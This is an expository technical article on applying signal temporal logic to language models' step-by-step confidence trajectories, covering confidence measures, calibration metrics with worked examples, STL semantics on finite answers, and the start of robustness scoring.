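# Signal Temporal Logic for Specifying How a Model's Confidence Changes Over Time

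## Confidence as a quantity that changes from step to step

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating properties of quantities that change over time, such as that a temperature eventually exceeds 80 degrees or that a vehicle's speed never jumps between two readings. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic described it in 2004 as a way to monitor continuous signals, and engineers have since used it in robot motion planning and control. In 2025, *Temporalizing Confidence* (Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues) applied STL to language models, programs that write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The paper treats a model's confidence at successive steps of an answer as a signal and uses STL formulas to describe how it changes. These formulas need a sequence of numbers, which can be produced in several ways that do not all give the same result.

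A sequence of confidence values can show a brief drop that a single score per answer, though simpler, would hide. *Confidence over Time* (Mao, Venkat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, answering an ordering puzzle from Big-Bench Hard, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The model's confidence is high for most of the answer, dips sharply at one step and recovers. The average over the steps is 0.952, but the answer is wrong. In the same figure, a correct arithmetic answer averages 0.984 and another wrong answer averages 0.906, so a cut-off between 0.906 and 0.952 would reject the second wrong answer but accept the first.

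An average can hide a drop in confidence at a single step. In an invented example, eight steps have confidence 0.98 and a ninth has 0.73. The average is about 0.952, the same as if all nine steps had confidence 0.952. Mao and colleagues chose their example to recommend a method, and one answer cannot establish that dips generally accompany mistakes. Testing whether they do requires the confidence at each step, which can't be recovered from the average.

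The whole sequence c_1, ..., c_T, with one value for each of the T steps of an answer, is the answer's confidence trajectory.

### Getting one number per step

The steps come from the chain of thought, the reasoning that models now usually write out before they commit to an answer. Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that prompting a model for intermediate steps substantially improves its accuracy on multi-step problems, and developers have since trained "reasoning models" that produce long traces unprompted. The written steps may not reflect the process that actually leads to the answer, and *STEP* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) states that they do so is a key assumption of every method that scores trajectories, including its own.

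The cheapest source of confidence is the model's ordinary output. Before each token the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and anyone with access to those probabilities can look up the one for the token it then wrote. Multiplying them over a whole answer gives the probability of that exact text, which makes a poor measure of confidence because it shrinks with length: 200 tokens at 0.98 each have a joint probability of about 0.018, and 400 such tokens about 0.0003. Mao and colleagues therefore take an average within each step. If step j contains L_j tokens, its confidence is

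s_j = (1 / L_j) · Σ P(token | prefix),

where the sum runs over the tokens of step j and the prefix is the question plus everything the model wrote before that token. The values s_1, ..., s_T then serve as the trajectory. Averaging inside a step has the same weakness as averaging over steps, only on a smaller scale. In a step of 20 tokens, 19 may be connecting words at 0.99 and the twentieth a crucial figure at 0.30, and s_j still comes to 0.96.

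Yu and colleagues aim at the answer itself. They cut the reasoning off after step i, append a short prompt for the answer, and read off how the model's probability divides among the options of a multiple-choice question. If z_i(a) is the model's raw score for option a at that point, then

q_i(a) = exp(z_i(a)) / Σ_b exp(z_i(b)),

with the sum over all options b. The trajectory consists of the values q_i(â) for the option â that the model eventually chose. This takes one extra pass through the model per step and no new text. It also takes a fixed list of options, and it works only in hindsight, since nobody knows â until the answer is finished.

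Confidence can also be measured by prompting the model to state, as a percentage or in words, how likely its answer is to be correct. This method is appealing largely because it works even with commercial models that hide their token probabilities. But a stated confidence is itself generated text. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that it may reflect training patterns, the wording of the prompt or the fluency of the preceding reasoning, and it need not correspond to any calibrated probability inside the model.

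Another way to measure confidence is with a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether the answer is right from the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing and generating text). Probes must be trained on labelled answers, and Yu and colleagues object that they are sensitive to a change of task or model. Agreement among several sampled answers to the same question is a popular score for whole answers, but a trajectory of such scores would require fresh samples at every step.

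### Checking confidence against correctness

To compare these measures one needs a way of marking them. Take n answers, and let p_i be the confidence in answer i (a single number, perhaps one computed from a trajectory) and y_i the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is calibrated if, among answers with confidence p, a share p is correct:

Pr(y = 1 | p) = p.

Of the answers with confidence 0.8, then, 80% should be right. The usual measure of departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin m by the number n_m of answers in it:

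ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |acc_m − conf_m|.

The Brier score does without bins and averages the squared error of each forecast:

Brier = (1 / n) · Σ_i (p_i − y_i)².

Lower is better for both. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) asks a different question, namely how often a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one. With R right and W wrong answers,

AUROC = (1 / (R·W)) · Σ [1 if p_right > p_wrong, ½ if they are equal, 0 otherwise],

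where the sum runs over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Perfect separation gives 1, and chance gives 0.5.

Five answers are enough to show how ECE, the Brier score and AUROC can diverge. Three have confidence 0.9, and two of those are right. Two have confidence 0.4, and one of those is right. The first bin has a gap of 0.9 − 0.667 = 0.233 and the second a gap of 0.1, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.18. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.01, 0.81, 0.36 and 0.16, so the Brier score, their average, is 0.27. There are six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in two pairs, which count as 1 each, equal confidence in three, which count as 0.5 each, and lower confidence in one, which counts as 0. AUROC is therefore 3.5 / 6, or 0.58. The table compares this forecast with two that ignore the answers.

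| Confidence in the five answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| always 0.6 (the overall accuracy) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| always 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The second row is the awkward one. A forecaster who gives every answer the overall accuracy has an ECE of exactly zero and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Oberman, Finlay and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models*, make the point with a decomposition of the Brier score. If a is the overall accuracy, and all answers in a bin share one confidence value, then

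Brier = a(1 − a) − resolution + calibration error.

Resolution is the variance of accuracy across the bins, and the calibration error here is the average squared gap. For the five answers, this gives 0.24 − 0.007 + 0.037 = 0.27. The constant forecast has no calibration error and no resolution, yet in this example it scores better on two of the three measures because the informative forecast has so little resolution and such a large calibration error. A low ECE alone is weak evidence that a confidence score is useful, so *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE.

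Always reporting 0.5 confidence, as in the third row, gives a squared error of 0.25 on every answer, right or wrong, and so a Brier score of 0.25 on any set of questions. A method with a higher score does worse than this baseline.

ECE and the Brier score also constrain each other: the Brier score can never be smaller than the square of the ECE. ECE takes the mean of p_i − y_i in each bin and drops the sign. Positive and negative differences inside a bin may cancel, so ECE is at most the plain average of |p_i − y_i| over all answers. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and the average of the squares is the Brier score. Hence

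ECE² ≤ Brier.

*Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) proves a longer chain of inequalities among calibration measures that includes this bound. The bound also holds for averages over several test sets, but it depends on using each bin's mean confidence. Using the bin's midpoint instead can give an ECE of 0.05 and a Brier score of 0 for a forecaster who always says 1.0 and is always right. With the standard definition, which uses the mean, an ECE of 0.5 requires a Brier score of at least 0.25, so a table that pairs that ECE with a lower Brier score contains an error.

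Gruber and Buettner show that the usual estimate of ECE is biased upwards and that the bias grows as the test set shrinks. They also show that the bias changes fastest with sample size for well-calibrated models. With few answers per bin, accuracy differs from confidence by chance, and ECE counts every such difference as miscalibration.

### What each measure is a probability of

A token probability measures how likely a piece of text is to come next, and a false statement in familiar phrasing can be very likely text. When the whole answer is a single token, such as a multiple-choice letter or a yes or no, the probability of the text is nearly the same as the probability that the answer is correct, and token probabilities have a good record as confidence scores. Over several sentences of reasoning, the two diverge. Yu and colleagues compared scores on the same chain-of-thought answers to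 MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. For Qwen2.5-7B, a maximum-probability score from the output tokens had an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance, while the average of q_i(â) over the steps reached 0.75. For Llama-3-8B, the two scores had AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.82.

So the probability of the eventual answer carries information that the probability of the text lacks, but it measures how far the model has settled on â, which may be wrong. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked this quantity in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text, on visual mathematics problems, and found that it grew at much the same rate whether the final answer was right or wrong. The curves show growth since the start of the reasoning, so right answers may have started from a higher level. They are also averaged over many answers, which hides individual ups and downs. *Early Stopping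 for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) plots single trajectories from two text-only reasoning models. In its representative examples, the trajectories for correct answers reach a stable plateau early, while those for incorrect answers run longer and fluctuate.

Stated confidence is another distinct quantity. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is just token probability put into words. They had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and rate its confidence in each answer. Six measures derived from token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, while the model's activations at the line break just after the answer explained 38%. Replacing those activations in a high-confidence answer with ones from a low-confidence answer lowered the stated confidence, even though the question and answer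 stayed the same, which suggests that the link is more than a correlation.

In a companion paper, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) scored the same model's answers to 7,227 trivia questions by token probability and by stated confidence. The two measures separated right from wrong answers about equally well (AUROC 0.76 and 0.74), but stated confidence was better calibrated (ECE 0.13, against 0.20 for token probability). They then showed the model its own answers and had it judge whether each was correct. Among the wrong answers, token probability did not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.48), but stated confidence did (0.74). These were short factual answers without any chain of thought, and each measure gave one value per answer. The measures are unlikely to become interchangeable when a model reasons in steps, but the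 experiment does not test that.

Any one of these measures can still be high when the model is wrong. On one vector problem that the model got wrong, Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues recorded confidences of 0.99 from token probabilities, 0.98 from self-evaluation and 0.99 from an internal measure.

It also matters when one asks. Finlay and colleagues separate two quantities. Before the model starts, confidence can depend only on the question x:

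p_before = P(correct | x).

Afterwards it can depend on the reasoning z and the answer ŷ as well:

p_after = P(correct | x, z, ŷ).

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in six attempts out of ten. Its ideal confidence before an attempt is 0.6. After the attempt, the answer is either right or wrong, so the ideal confidence is 1 or 0. The two values can therefore differ even when both are perfectly calibrated. Finlay and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to give both, scoring the first against the success rate over many attempts and the second against the attempt at hand. On a mathematics benchmark, the model's ECE was 52.5% lower than that of the best competing method with a single confidence value.

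Models usually, but not always, judge their confidence better after seeing their solution. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for confidence estimates before and after they solved the same problems. On mathematics, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.500, exactly chance, to 0.791. On logic puzzles, Claude's estimates worsened, with ECE rising from 0.341 to 0.472 and AUROC falling from 0.767 to 0.695, while GPT-5.4's ECE fell from 0.483 to 0.286. Kale capped outputs at 450 tokens, which is tight for a multi-step puzzle and may have reduced the number of correct answers. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models beat comparable non-reasoning models on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 settings, and attributes this to the way they adjust their confidence as they reason.

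A confidence value requested partway through an answer falls between these two cases. It can depend on the question and the steps so far, and each new step changes the available evidence. We should therefore expect an honest forecaster's values to change somewhat from step to step.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

A trajectory also depends on where one cuts the text. The obvious places are the ends of sentences, line breaks, and explicit markers such as "Step 3:". Yu and colleagues prompt the model to put each logical step on its own line. Mao, Venkat and colleagues instead try a series of text patterns. The first matches the word "Step" with a number and a colon; it covers most responses and yields 8.7 segments on average. If it fails, they split at bullet points, and then at line breaks, with a minimum of 20 characters. A cruder option is to ignore the content and cut after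 a fixed number of tokens, or to slide a window along the text so that neighbouring segments overlap.

The choice of window length changes the confidence values. Suppose every token in a passage has probability 0.98 except for five in a row at 0.50. The mean over a 20-token window containing all five is 0.86, while the mean over a 50-token window containing them is 0.93. A requirement that confidence never fall below 0.9 would therefore fail with 20-token windows and hold with 50-token windows.

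Mao, Venkat and colleagues tested how much the way of dividing the text matters for their confidence estimator, which learns STL formulas from labelled answers. Because dividing the text again was resource-intensive, they did it only on a smaller set of mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B. Step markers gave the lowest ECE, at 0.085, followed by 50-token windows at 0.109, sentences at 0.139 and 20-token windows at 0.151. They explain this ranking by saying that their formulas describe transitions between coherent steps, and that mechanical cuts weaken that structure.

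The explanation fits the top of the ranking better than the middle. Sentences are surely more coherent than arbitrary blocks of 50 tokens, yet the blocks did better. Perhaps the length of the segments matters more than their coherence, since sentences and 20-token windows both tend to be short, and averages over short segments are noisy. The middle of the ranking may also be due to chance. The comparison has no error bars and uses a small sample, which distorts the measure used. In the paper's main results for this model on mathematics, the ECE of the full method had a standard deviation of 0.014 between test splits, more than half the gap between the step markers and the 50-token windows. The gap between the step markers and the 20-token windows is wider and less likely to be chance. But shorter windows also divide an answer into more pieces, and the number of pieces by itself shifts any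 score based on the lowest or highest value in a trajectory.

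## Writing properties of a trajectory in signal temporal logic

Dividing an answer into steps gives a list of confidence values, but one still has to state how those values should change. A program can't check that "confidence recovers after a dip" until someone decides how low a dip goes, how soon the recovery must come, and whether an answer that ends at its lowest point passes. Writing the property as an STL formula requires making these decisions.

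### From programs to signals

STL descends from linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 and which computer scientists use to specify how concurrent programs should behave. An LTL formula describes a sequence of states by joining statements that are true or false of a single state, such as "the printer is busy", with operators for "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". The LTL "eventually" has no deadline, so a server satisfies "every request eventually gets a reply" however late its replies are. Metric temporal logic attaches time bounds to the operators. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, added inequalities on real-valued quantities, so that people could write requirements on signals such as voltages. Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe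 STL as LTL extended in two independent directions, from discrete to continuous time and from true-or-false statements to numerical ones.

Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, give a typical requirement from circuit design. A signal x must always stay between −6 and 6. Whenever a trigger switches on, x must also come within 1 of zero in at most 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. As a formula:

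□ ( |x| < 6 ∧ ( trigger rises → ◇[0,600] □[0,300] (|x| < 1) ) )

Here □ means "always", ◇ "eventually", ∧ "and", and → "if ... then". The same pattern can describe a confidence trajectory in which, whenever confidence falls below 0.5, it rises above 0.7 within two steps and stays there for one more step.

Time in a confidence trajectory is discrete, since nothing lies between step 3 and step 4. In discrete time, as Bartocci and colleagues point out, a bounded operator is only shorthand. With ○ for "at the next step" and ∨ for "or", "q within two to three steps" is (○○q) ∨ (○○○q). So the temporal formulas that researchers write for language models are, strictly speaking, formulas of LTL on finite sequences, with inequalities in place of plain statements. The name STL is still apt because these researchers also use STL's robustness, a number for how well a trajectory satisfies a formula. But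 results about LTL on finite sequences apply to these formulas too, and some of them are awkward for confidence trajectories.

### When a formula is true

Every STL formula has one of these forms, with vertical bars between the alternatives:

φ := c > τ | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | φ ∨ ψ | φ U[a,b] ψ | ◇[a,b] φ | □[a,b] φ

The simplest formula, c > τ, is a predicate, which is an inequality on the signal at one moment. The comparison can also be ≥, < or ≤. Maler and Ničković also allow =, but *Robustness Analysis for Value-Freezing Signal Temporal Logic* (2013) treats equality as having little practical value because a small disturbance can make it false. The other forms build larger formulas from smaller ones, using ¬ for "not" and U for "until".

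A formula is true or false at a particular step. Write (c, t) ⊨ φ for "φ is true of trajectory c at step t", and let T be the last step. The rules are:

- (c, t) ⊨ c > τ if c_t > τ.
- (c, t) ⊨ ¬φ if φ is not true at t.
- (c, t) ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if both are true at t, and (c, t) ⊨ φ ∨ ψ if at least one is.
- (c, t) ⊨ φ U[a,b] ψ if ψ is true at some step t′ from t + a to t + b, no later than T, and φ is true at every step from t up to but not including t′.

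The interval counts forward from step t, so at step 1 the interval [0,4] covers steps 1 to 5. A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trajectory's first step.

"Eventually" and "always" need no rules of their own, because both follow from "until":

◇[a,b] φ = true U[a,b] φ

□[a,b] φ = ¬ ◇[a,b] ¬φ

"True" stands for a statement that holds at every step. When it comes before U, the condition on the steps before t′ is always met, so φ only has to hold at some step in the interval. And φ always holds in an interval exactly when φ fails at no step in the interval.

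Take a five-step answer with the trajectory

c = (0.60, 0.70, 0.40, 0.80, 0.90).

The formula □[0,4] (c > 0.5) is false if c ≤ 0.5 at any step in the interval, and this happens at step 3. The formula (c ≥ 0.4) U[0,4] (c > 0.8) is true because confidence exceeds 0.8 at step 5 and never falls below 0.4 before then. Raising the 0.4 to 0.5 makes it false, again because of step 3.

Definitions of "until" differ in small ways that can change whether a formula is true. The rule above, which Ghorbel and Prabhu (2024) use for sampled signals in *Fast Robust Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic with Value Freezing Operators*, requires φ to hold already at step t. Bartocci and colleagues use a strict version, in which φ need hold only at the steps between t and t′. In the example, (c > 0.65) U[0,4] (c ≥ 0.7) is false under Ghorbel and Prabhu's rule because confidence starts at 0.60, but true under the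 strict rule because confidence reaches 0.70 at step 2 and no step lies between 1 and 2. The choice of rule does not affect ◇ and □.

Mao, Venkat and colleagues leave "until" out of their grammar altogether, on the ground that "always" and "eventually" suffice for the patterns they want. With bounded intervals this costs them only brevity, because one can list the cases. For instance, φ U[0,2] ψ is true if

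- ψ holds now,
- φ holds now and ψ one step later, or
- φ holds now and one step later, and ψ two steps later.

The operators ◇[1,1] and ◇[2,2] are enough to write all of this.

We evaluate a nested formula from the inside out, recording whether each part is true at every step. The table shows these values for two formulas, one for high confidence at two consecutive steps and one for a dip followed by a recovery.

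| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence c | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| c ≥ 0.8 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| □[0,1] (c ≥ 0.8) | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| ◇[1,2] (c > 0.7) | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| c < 0.5 ∧ ◇[1,2] (c > 0.7) | no | no | yes | no | no |

The formula □[0,1] (c ≥ 0.8) gets a "yes" at step 5 even though there is no step 6 to check, because the rules consider only steps that exist.

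### The named properties on one trajectory

Most of the properties that matter for confidence can be written in one line. Two of them use the change since the previous step, Δ_t = c_t − c_(t−1). In the example, this change is +0.10, −0.30, +0.40 and +0.10 at steps 2 to 5.

| Property | Formula at step 1 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual confidence | ◇[0,4] (c > 0.8) | true | 0.90 at step 5 |
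| Always above 0.5 | □[0,4] (c > 0.5) | false | 0.40 at step 3 |
| No sharp drop | □[1,4] (Δ ≥ −0.2) | false | −0.30 at step 3 |
| Local smoothness | □[1,4] (−0.25 ≤ Δ ≤ 0.25) | false | −0.30 at step 3, +0.40 at step 4 |
| Confident for two consecutive steps | ◇[0,3] □[0,1] (c ≥ 0.8) | true | steps 4 and 5 |
| Dip followed by recovery | ◇[0,4] (c < 0.5 ∧ ◇[1,2] (c > 0.7)) | true | 0.40 at step 3, 0.80 at step 4 |

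Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues define three properties, eventual confidence, no sharp drop and local smoothness, with thresholds τ, ε and δ in place of the numbers. Their meaning depends a good deal on the thresholds. The example satisfies eventual confidence only because of its last step, since 0.80 does not exceed 0.8. For the same reason, the formula for two consecutive steps changes from true to false if ≥ is replaced with >.

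Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues call the no-sharp-drop property "Always Stable or Increasing", but this name overstates what the formula requires. The trajectory 0.90, 0.75, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 falls at every step, yet it satisfies the formula with ε = 0.2 because no step loses more than 0.15. It also satisfies local smoothness. Both formulas limit the size of each change but not the total change over the trajectory.

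Local smoothness also limits rises in confidence. The example violates it once when confidence falls and again when it rises, so a model whose confidence drops at a mistake and promptly recovers can fail twice. Smoothness rules out sharp drops only if δ is no larger than ε. With δ = 0.25 and ε = 0.2, for example, a fall of 0.22 satisfies smoothness but is also a sharp drop.

The formula for a dip and recovery is true as soon as one dip recovers, whatever happens to the others. To require it of every dip, one writes

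□[0,4] (c < 0.5 → ◇[1,2] (c > 0.7)),

which is also true of the example. But this version is true of any trajectory that never falls below 0.5, because an "if" that never applies cannot be violated. Someone who wants at least one dip, with a recovery after each, needs both formulas joined by ∧. Neither formula checks that confidence was higher before the low step, so an answer that starts at 0.40 and rises to 0.80 counts as a dip followed by a recovery. Adding an earlier condition fixes this:

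◇[0,4] (c ≥ 0.6 ∧ ◇[1,1] (c < 0.5 ∧ ◇[1,2] (c > 0.7))).

In the example, steps 2, 3 and 4 fit the pattern.

### Changes, distant comparisons and averages

A predicate in the basic grammar compares the signal at one step with a constant. "Confidence fell by more than 0.2" involves two steps, so no single predicate on c can express it. Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues, and Mao, Venkat and colleagues, both compute the differences Δ_t beforehand and write predicates about those. STL allows this derived signal because a signal may have any number of components. However, the definition of change, including its edge cases, is then outside the logic. Step 1 has no predecessor, so the intervals for Δ in the table begin at 1. If a program padded the trajectory with c_0 = 0, it would record a jump of 0.60 at the start of the example, and hardly any confident answer would count as smooth.

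Dividing the text into smaller steps can also change whether a trajectory satisfies a formula. For example, a rise in confidence from 0.40 to 0.80 violates a smoothness bound of 0.25 if it happens in one step, but satisfies it if there is an intermediate step at 0.60.

When confidence takes only finitely many values, as when a model states it in whole percentages, we don't need the derived signal. For each possible value v, we write "whenever c ≥ v, the next step, if there is one, has c ≥ v − 0.2", and join these formulas with ∧. With 101 possible percentages, the result is long but exact. This doesn't work for averages of token probabilities, which can take any value between 0 and 1, because no finite list of thresholds covers them.

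Neighbouring steps are a fixed distance apart, which is what makes Δ easy to compute in advance. Suppose one wants confidence to return, after a dip, to its own level just before the dip. Where that level occurs, and how high it is, varies from answer to answer. A "freeze" operator handles this by storing a value for later use. Write v.φ for "store the current confidence under the name v, then evaluate φ". The requirement becomes

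◇[0,3] v.( ◇[1,1] (c < 0.5 ∧ ◇[1,2] (c ≥ v)) ).

In the example, v is 0.70 at step 2, and confidence then falls to 0.40 and rises to 0.80, so the formula is true. The trajectory (0.60, 0.90, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85) passes the earlier test for a dip and recovery, which uses a fixed threshold of 0.7, but fails this one because confidence never returns to 0.90.

Freezing was first applied to time. Timed propositional temporal logic stores the moment at which something happens, so a formula can refer to the time elapsed since then. *On Expressing and Monitoring Oscillatory Dynamics* (2012) added an operator to STL that stores the signal's value instead, and named the extended logic STL*. Brim, Dluhoš and colleagues (2014) published the journal version, *STL\**. The operator can compare later values with the first one. For example, v.( □[1,4] (c > v) ) means that confidence stays above its starting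 level, which is false in the example because 0.40 is below 0.60. The sharp-drop property can also now be written without a derived signal, as □[0,4] v.( □[1,1] (c ≥ v − 0.2) ).

A formula can store several values. Ghorbel and Prabhu give the example of a local maximum followed later by a local minimum, which requires two. A direct check of a formula with k stored values on a signal with n samples considers roughly n^(k+1) combinations, whereas the time to check an ordinary STL formula grows only in proportion to n. Ghorbel and Prabhu report that an earlier algorithm took over an hour on signals of 100 points with one stored value. Their own algorithm takes about three minutes to decide whether a formula with two stored values is true of a signal of 10,000 points.

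The amount of computation hardly matters for confidence trajectories, because an answer of nine steps with two stored values gives only 729 combinations. It would start to matter if the signal had one value per token and the answer ran to thousands of tokens. *The First-Order Logic of Signals* (Bakhirkin, Ferrère and colleagues, 2018) presents a still more expressive language, which combines first-order logic with arithmetic on signal values. No algorithm can decide for every formula in this language whether some signal satisfies it, but it is still possible to check a particular signal.

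The operators ◇ and □ test whether some step or every step meets a condition, so neither can compute an average. Mao, Venkat and colleagues nevertheless include two conditions that depend on averages among the basic templates from which they build formulas. One requires mean confidence at the end to exceed mean confidence at the start by some margin, and the other requires the variance over the answer to stay below a bound. They can be joined to other formulas with ∧ and ∨, but they contain no temporal operator. They are ordinary statistics with a threshold, so if they separate right from wrong answers, little of that success would be due to temporal logic.

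Variance also cannot replace smoothness. The example has a mean of 0.68 and a variance of 0.0296. Sorting its values into (0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90) leaves both unchanged, but the sorted trajectory never changes by more than 0.20 between consecutive steps, so it satisfies local smoothness, which the original violates.

Sorting the confidence values also doesn't change whether two of the temporal formulas are true. Over a whole answer, ◇ (c > 0.8) depends only on the highest value and □ (c > 0.5) only on the lowest. Order matters only when a formula restricts the interval to part of the answer, combines temporal operators in certain ways, or refers to differences or stored values.

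### When the answer ends before the interval does

LTL was originally defined over infinite sequences, but an answer has a finite number of steps. The example has five, and at step 1 the formula ◇[5,9] (c > 0.8) refers to steps 6 to 10, so whether it holds depends on what one assumes about the missing steps.

| Treatment of missing steps | ◇[5,9] (c > 0.8) | □[5,9] (c > 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | false | true |
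| Repeat the last value (0.90) | true | false |
| Leave the verdict open | unknown | unknown |

Bartocci and colleagues ignore missing steps when they define truth, which makes "eventually" strict and "always" lenient. For the algorithms in the same survey, they assume the signal holds its final value forever. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the table shows that they can give opposite verdicts on the same answer, so a paper that uses bounded intervals needs to state which one it adopts. The "unknown" verdict comes from logics for signals that are still arriving. It suits an answer the model is still writing, but once the answer is complete, no further steps will come to settle the question.

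Ignoring missing steps can distort comparisons between short and long answers. Every answer of five steps or fewer satisfies both □[5,9] (c > 0.95) and □[5,9] (c ≤ 0.95). Whatever their confidence, short answers pass any "always" test on steps they don't reach and fail any "eventually" test on them. Counting from the end partly fixes this. At step 1, the interval [T−2, T−1] covers the last two steps of any answer with at least two steps. Mao, Venkat and colleagues use a template of this kind to require high confidence over a final stretch. However, T is known only when the answer is finished, so the interval can't be placed before then.

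The same convention explains the suspicious "yes" at step 5. Suppose one writes "confident for two consecutive steps" as ◇[0,4] □[0,1] (c > 0.8), so the outer interval runs to the end of the answer. Only step 5 exceeds 0.8, but at step 5 the inner interval contains just that step, so a single value makes the formula true. Shortening the outer interval to [0,3] avoids the problem when T is 5. If the length varies, one can write ◇ (c > 0.8 ∧ ◇[1,1] (c > 0.8)), where an operator without an interval ranges over all the remaining steps. At the last step, ◇[1,1] (c > 0.8) is false because there is no next step, so the formula is true only if two consecutive values exceed 0.8.

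On finite sequences, "next" has two versions. The strong version, ◇[1,1], requires a next step to exist, and the weak version, □[1,1], does not. They are easy to confuse. In *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014) examined the standard patterns of DECLARE, a framework for modelling business processes. Its designers had borrowed many of its formulas from LTL on infinite sequences. All the patterns but one kept their meaning on finite sequences. The exception was meant to prevent two tasks from occurring next to each other. Because it used the strong "next", it also prevented one of the tasks from coming last, which the pattern's informal descriptions did not mention.

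A similar mistake can happen with confidence. The property "a step above 0.8 is never followed immediately by one below 0.5" is true of the example when written as □ (c > 0.8 → □[1,1] (c ≥ 0.5)). The formula is false if ◇[1,1] replaces □[1,1], but only because the answer's most confident step is its last and has no step after it.

The end of the answer also defeats an obvious way of saying that confidence settles. On an infinite sequence, ◇□ (c ≥ τ), "eventually always", means that from some point on confidence never again falls below τ. On a finite one, De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, show that it is equivalent to a condition on the last step:

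◇□ (c ≥ τ) is true exactly when c_T ≥ τ.

If confidence stays at or above τ from some step to the end, then c_T ≥ τ at the final step T. Conversely, if c_T ≥ τ, then "always c ≥ τ" holds from step T, because no later steps remain. The trajectory (0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.90) therefore satisfies "eventually always c ≥ 0.8". Reversing the operators gives an equivalent condition, because □◇ (c ≥ τ) requires every step to have a present or later step with c ≥ τ, and at step T the only candidate is T.

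A requirement that confidence settle must specify for how long. Evaluated at step 1, the formula □[T−2, T−1] (c ≥ 0.8) requires confidence to be at least 0.8 at both of the last two steps, which is true of the running example. Extending the interval to the last three steps makes the formula false because confidence is 0.40 at the third-to-last step.

As De Giacomo and Vardi note, ◇ inside □ keeps a useful meaning when an "if" stands between them, as in the requirement that every dip recover. Even so, some formulas of that kind are impossible to satisfy on a finite answer. Call a step high if c ≥ 0.7 and low if c < 0.5. One might describe oscillation by requiring that every high step have a later low step and every low step a later high one. On an infinite signal this works. In an answer, the last step that is either high or low has no successor of the opposite kind, so the only trajectories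 that satisfy the requirement are those with no high or low steps at all, which are the ones that do not oscillate. De Giacomo and colleagues give the same combination, with an added condition that at least one of the events occurs, as an example of a formula that is satisfiable on infinite sequences and unsatisfiable on finite ones. For an answer one has to spell out the number of swings. For a high step, then a low one, then another high one, the formula is

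◇ (c ≥ 0.7 ∧ ◇ (c < 0.5 ∧ ◇ (c ≥ 0.7))),

and steps 2, 3 and 4 of the example satisfy it.

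## How robustness is computed

An answer satisfies ◇ (c > 0.8) if its confidence peaks at 0.81 or 0.99, but not if it peaks at 0.79. A small measurement error could account for the difference between 0.79 and 0.81. Robustness, written ρ, is a number whose sign shows whether the answer satisfies the formula and whose size shows by how much it passes or fails.

Fainekos and Pappas introduced this score in 2006, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications*, for finite sequences of measurements. Their opening example requires a signal to rise above 10 within two time units whenever it falls below −10. Two signals satisfy the requirement, but one barely does, and a little added noise makes it fail. Fainekos and Pappas extended the score to continuous time in 2009, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. Donzé and Maler restated it for STL in 2010, in *Robust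 Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*.

### From truth values to numbers

Every rule for truth has a counterpart that gives a number. Write ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at step t.

- ρ(c ≥ τ, t) = c_t − τ, and ρ(c ≤ τ, t) = τ − c_t.
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t).
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) = min( ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) ).
- ρ(φ ∨ ψ, t) = max( ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) ).
- ρ(□[a,b] φ, t) is the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over the steps t′ from t + a to t + b.
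- ρ(◇[a,b] φ, t) is the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same steps.
- ρ(φ U[a,b] ψ, t) = max over t′ of min( ρ(ψ, t′), min over t″ of ρ(φ, t″) ), where t′ runs from t + a to t + b and t″ from t to t′ − 1.

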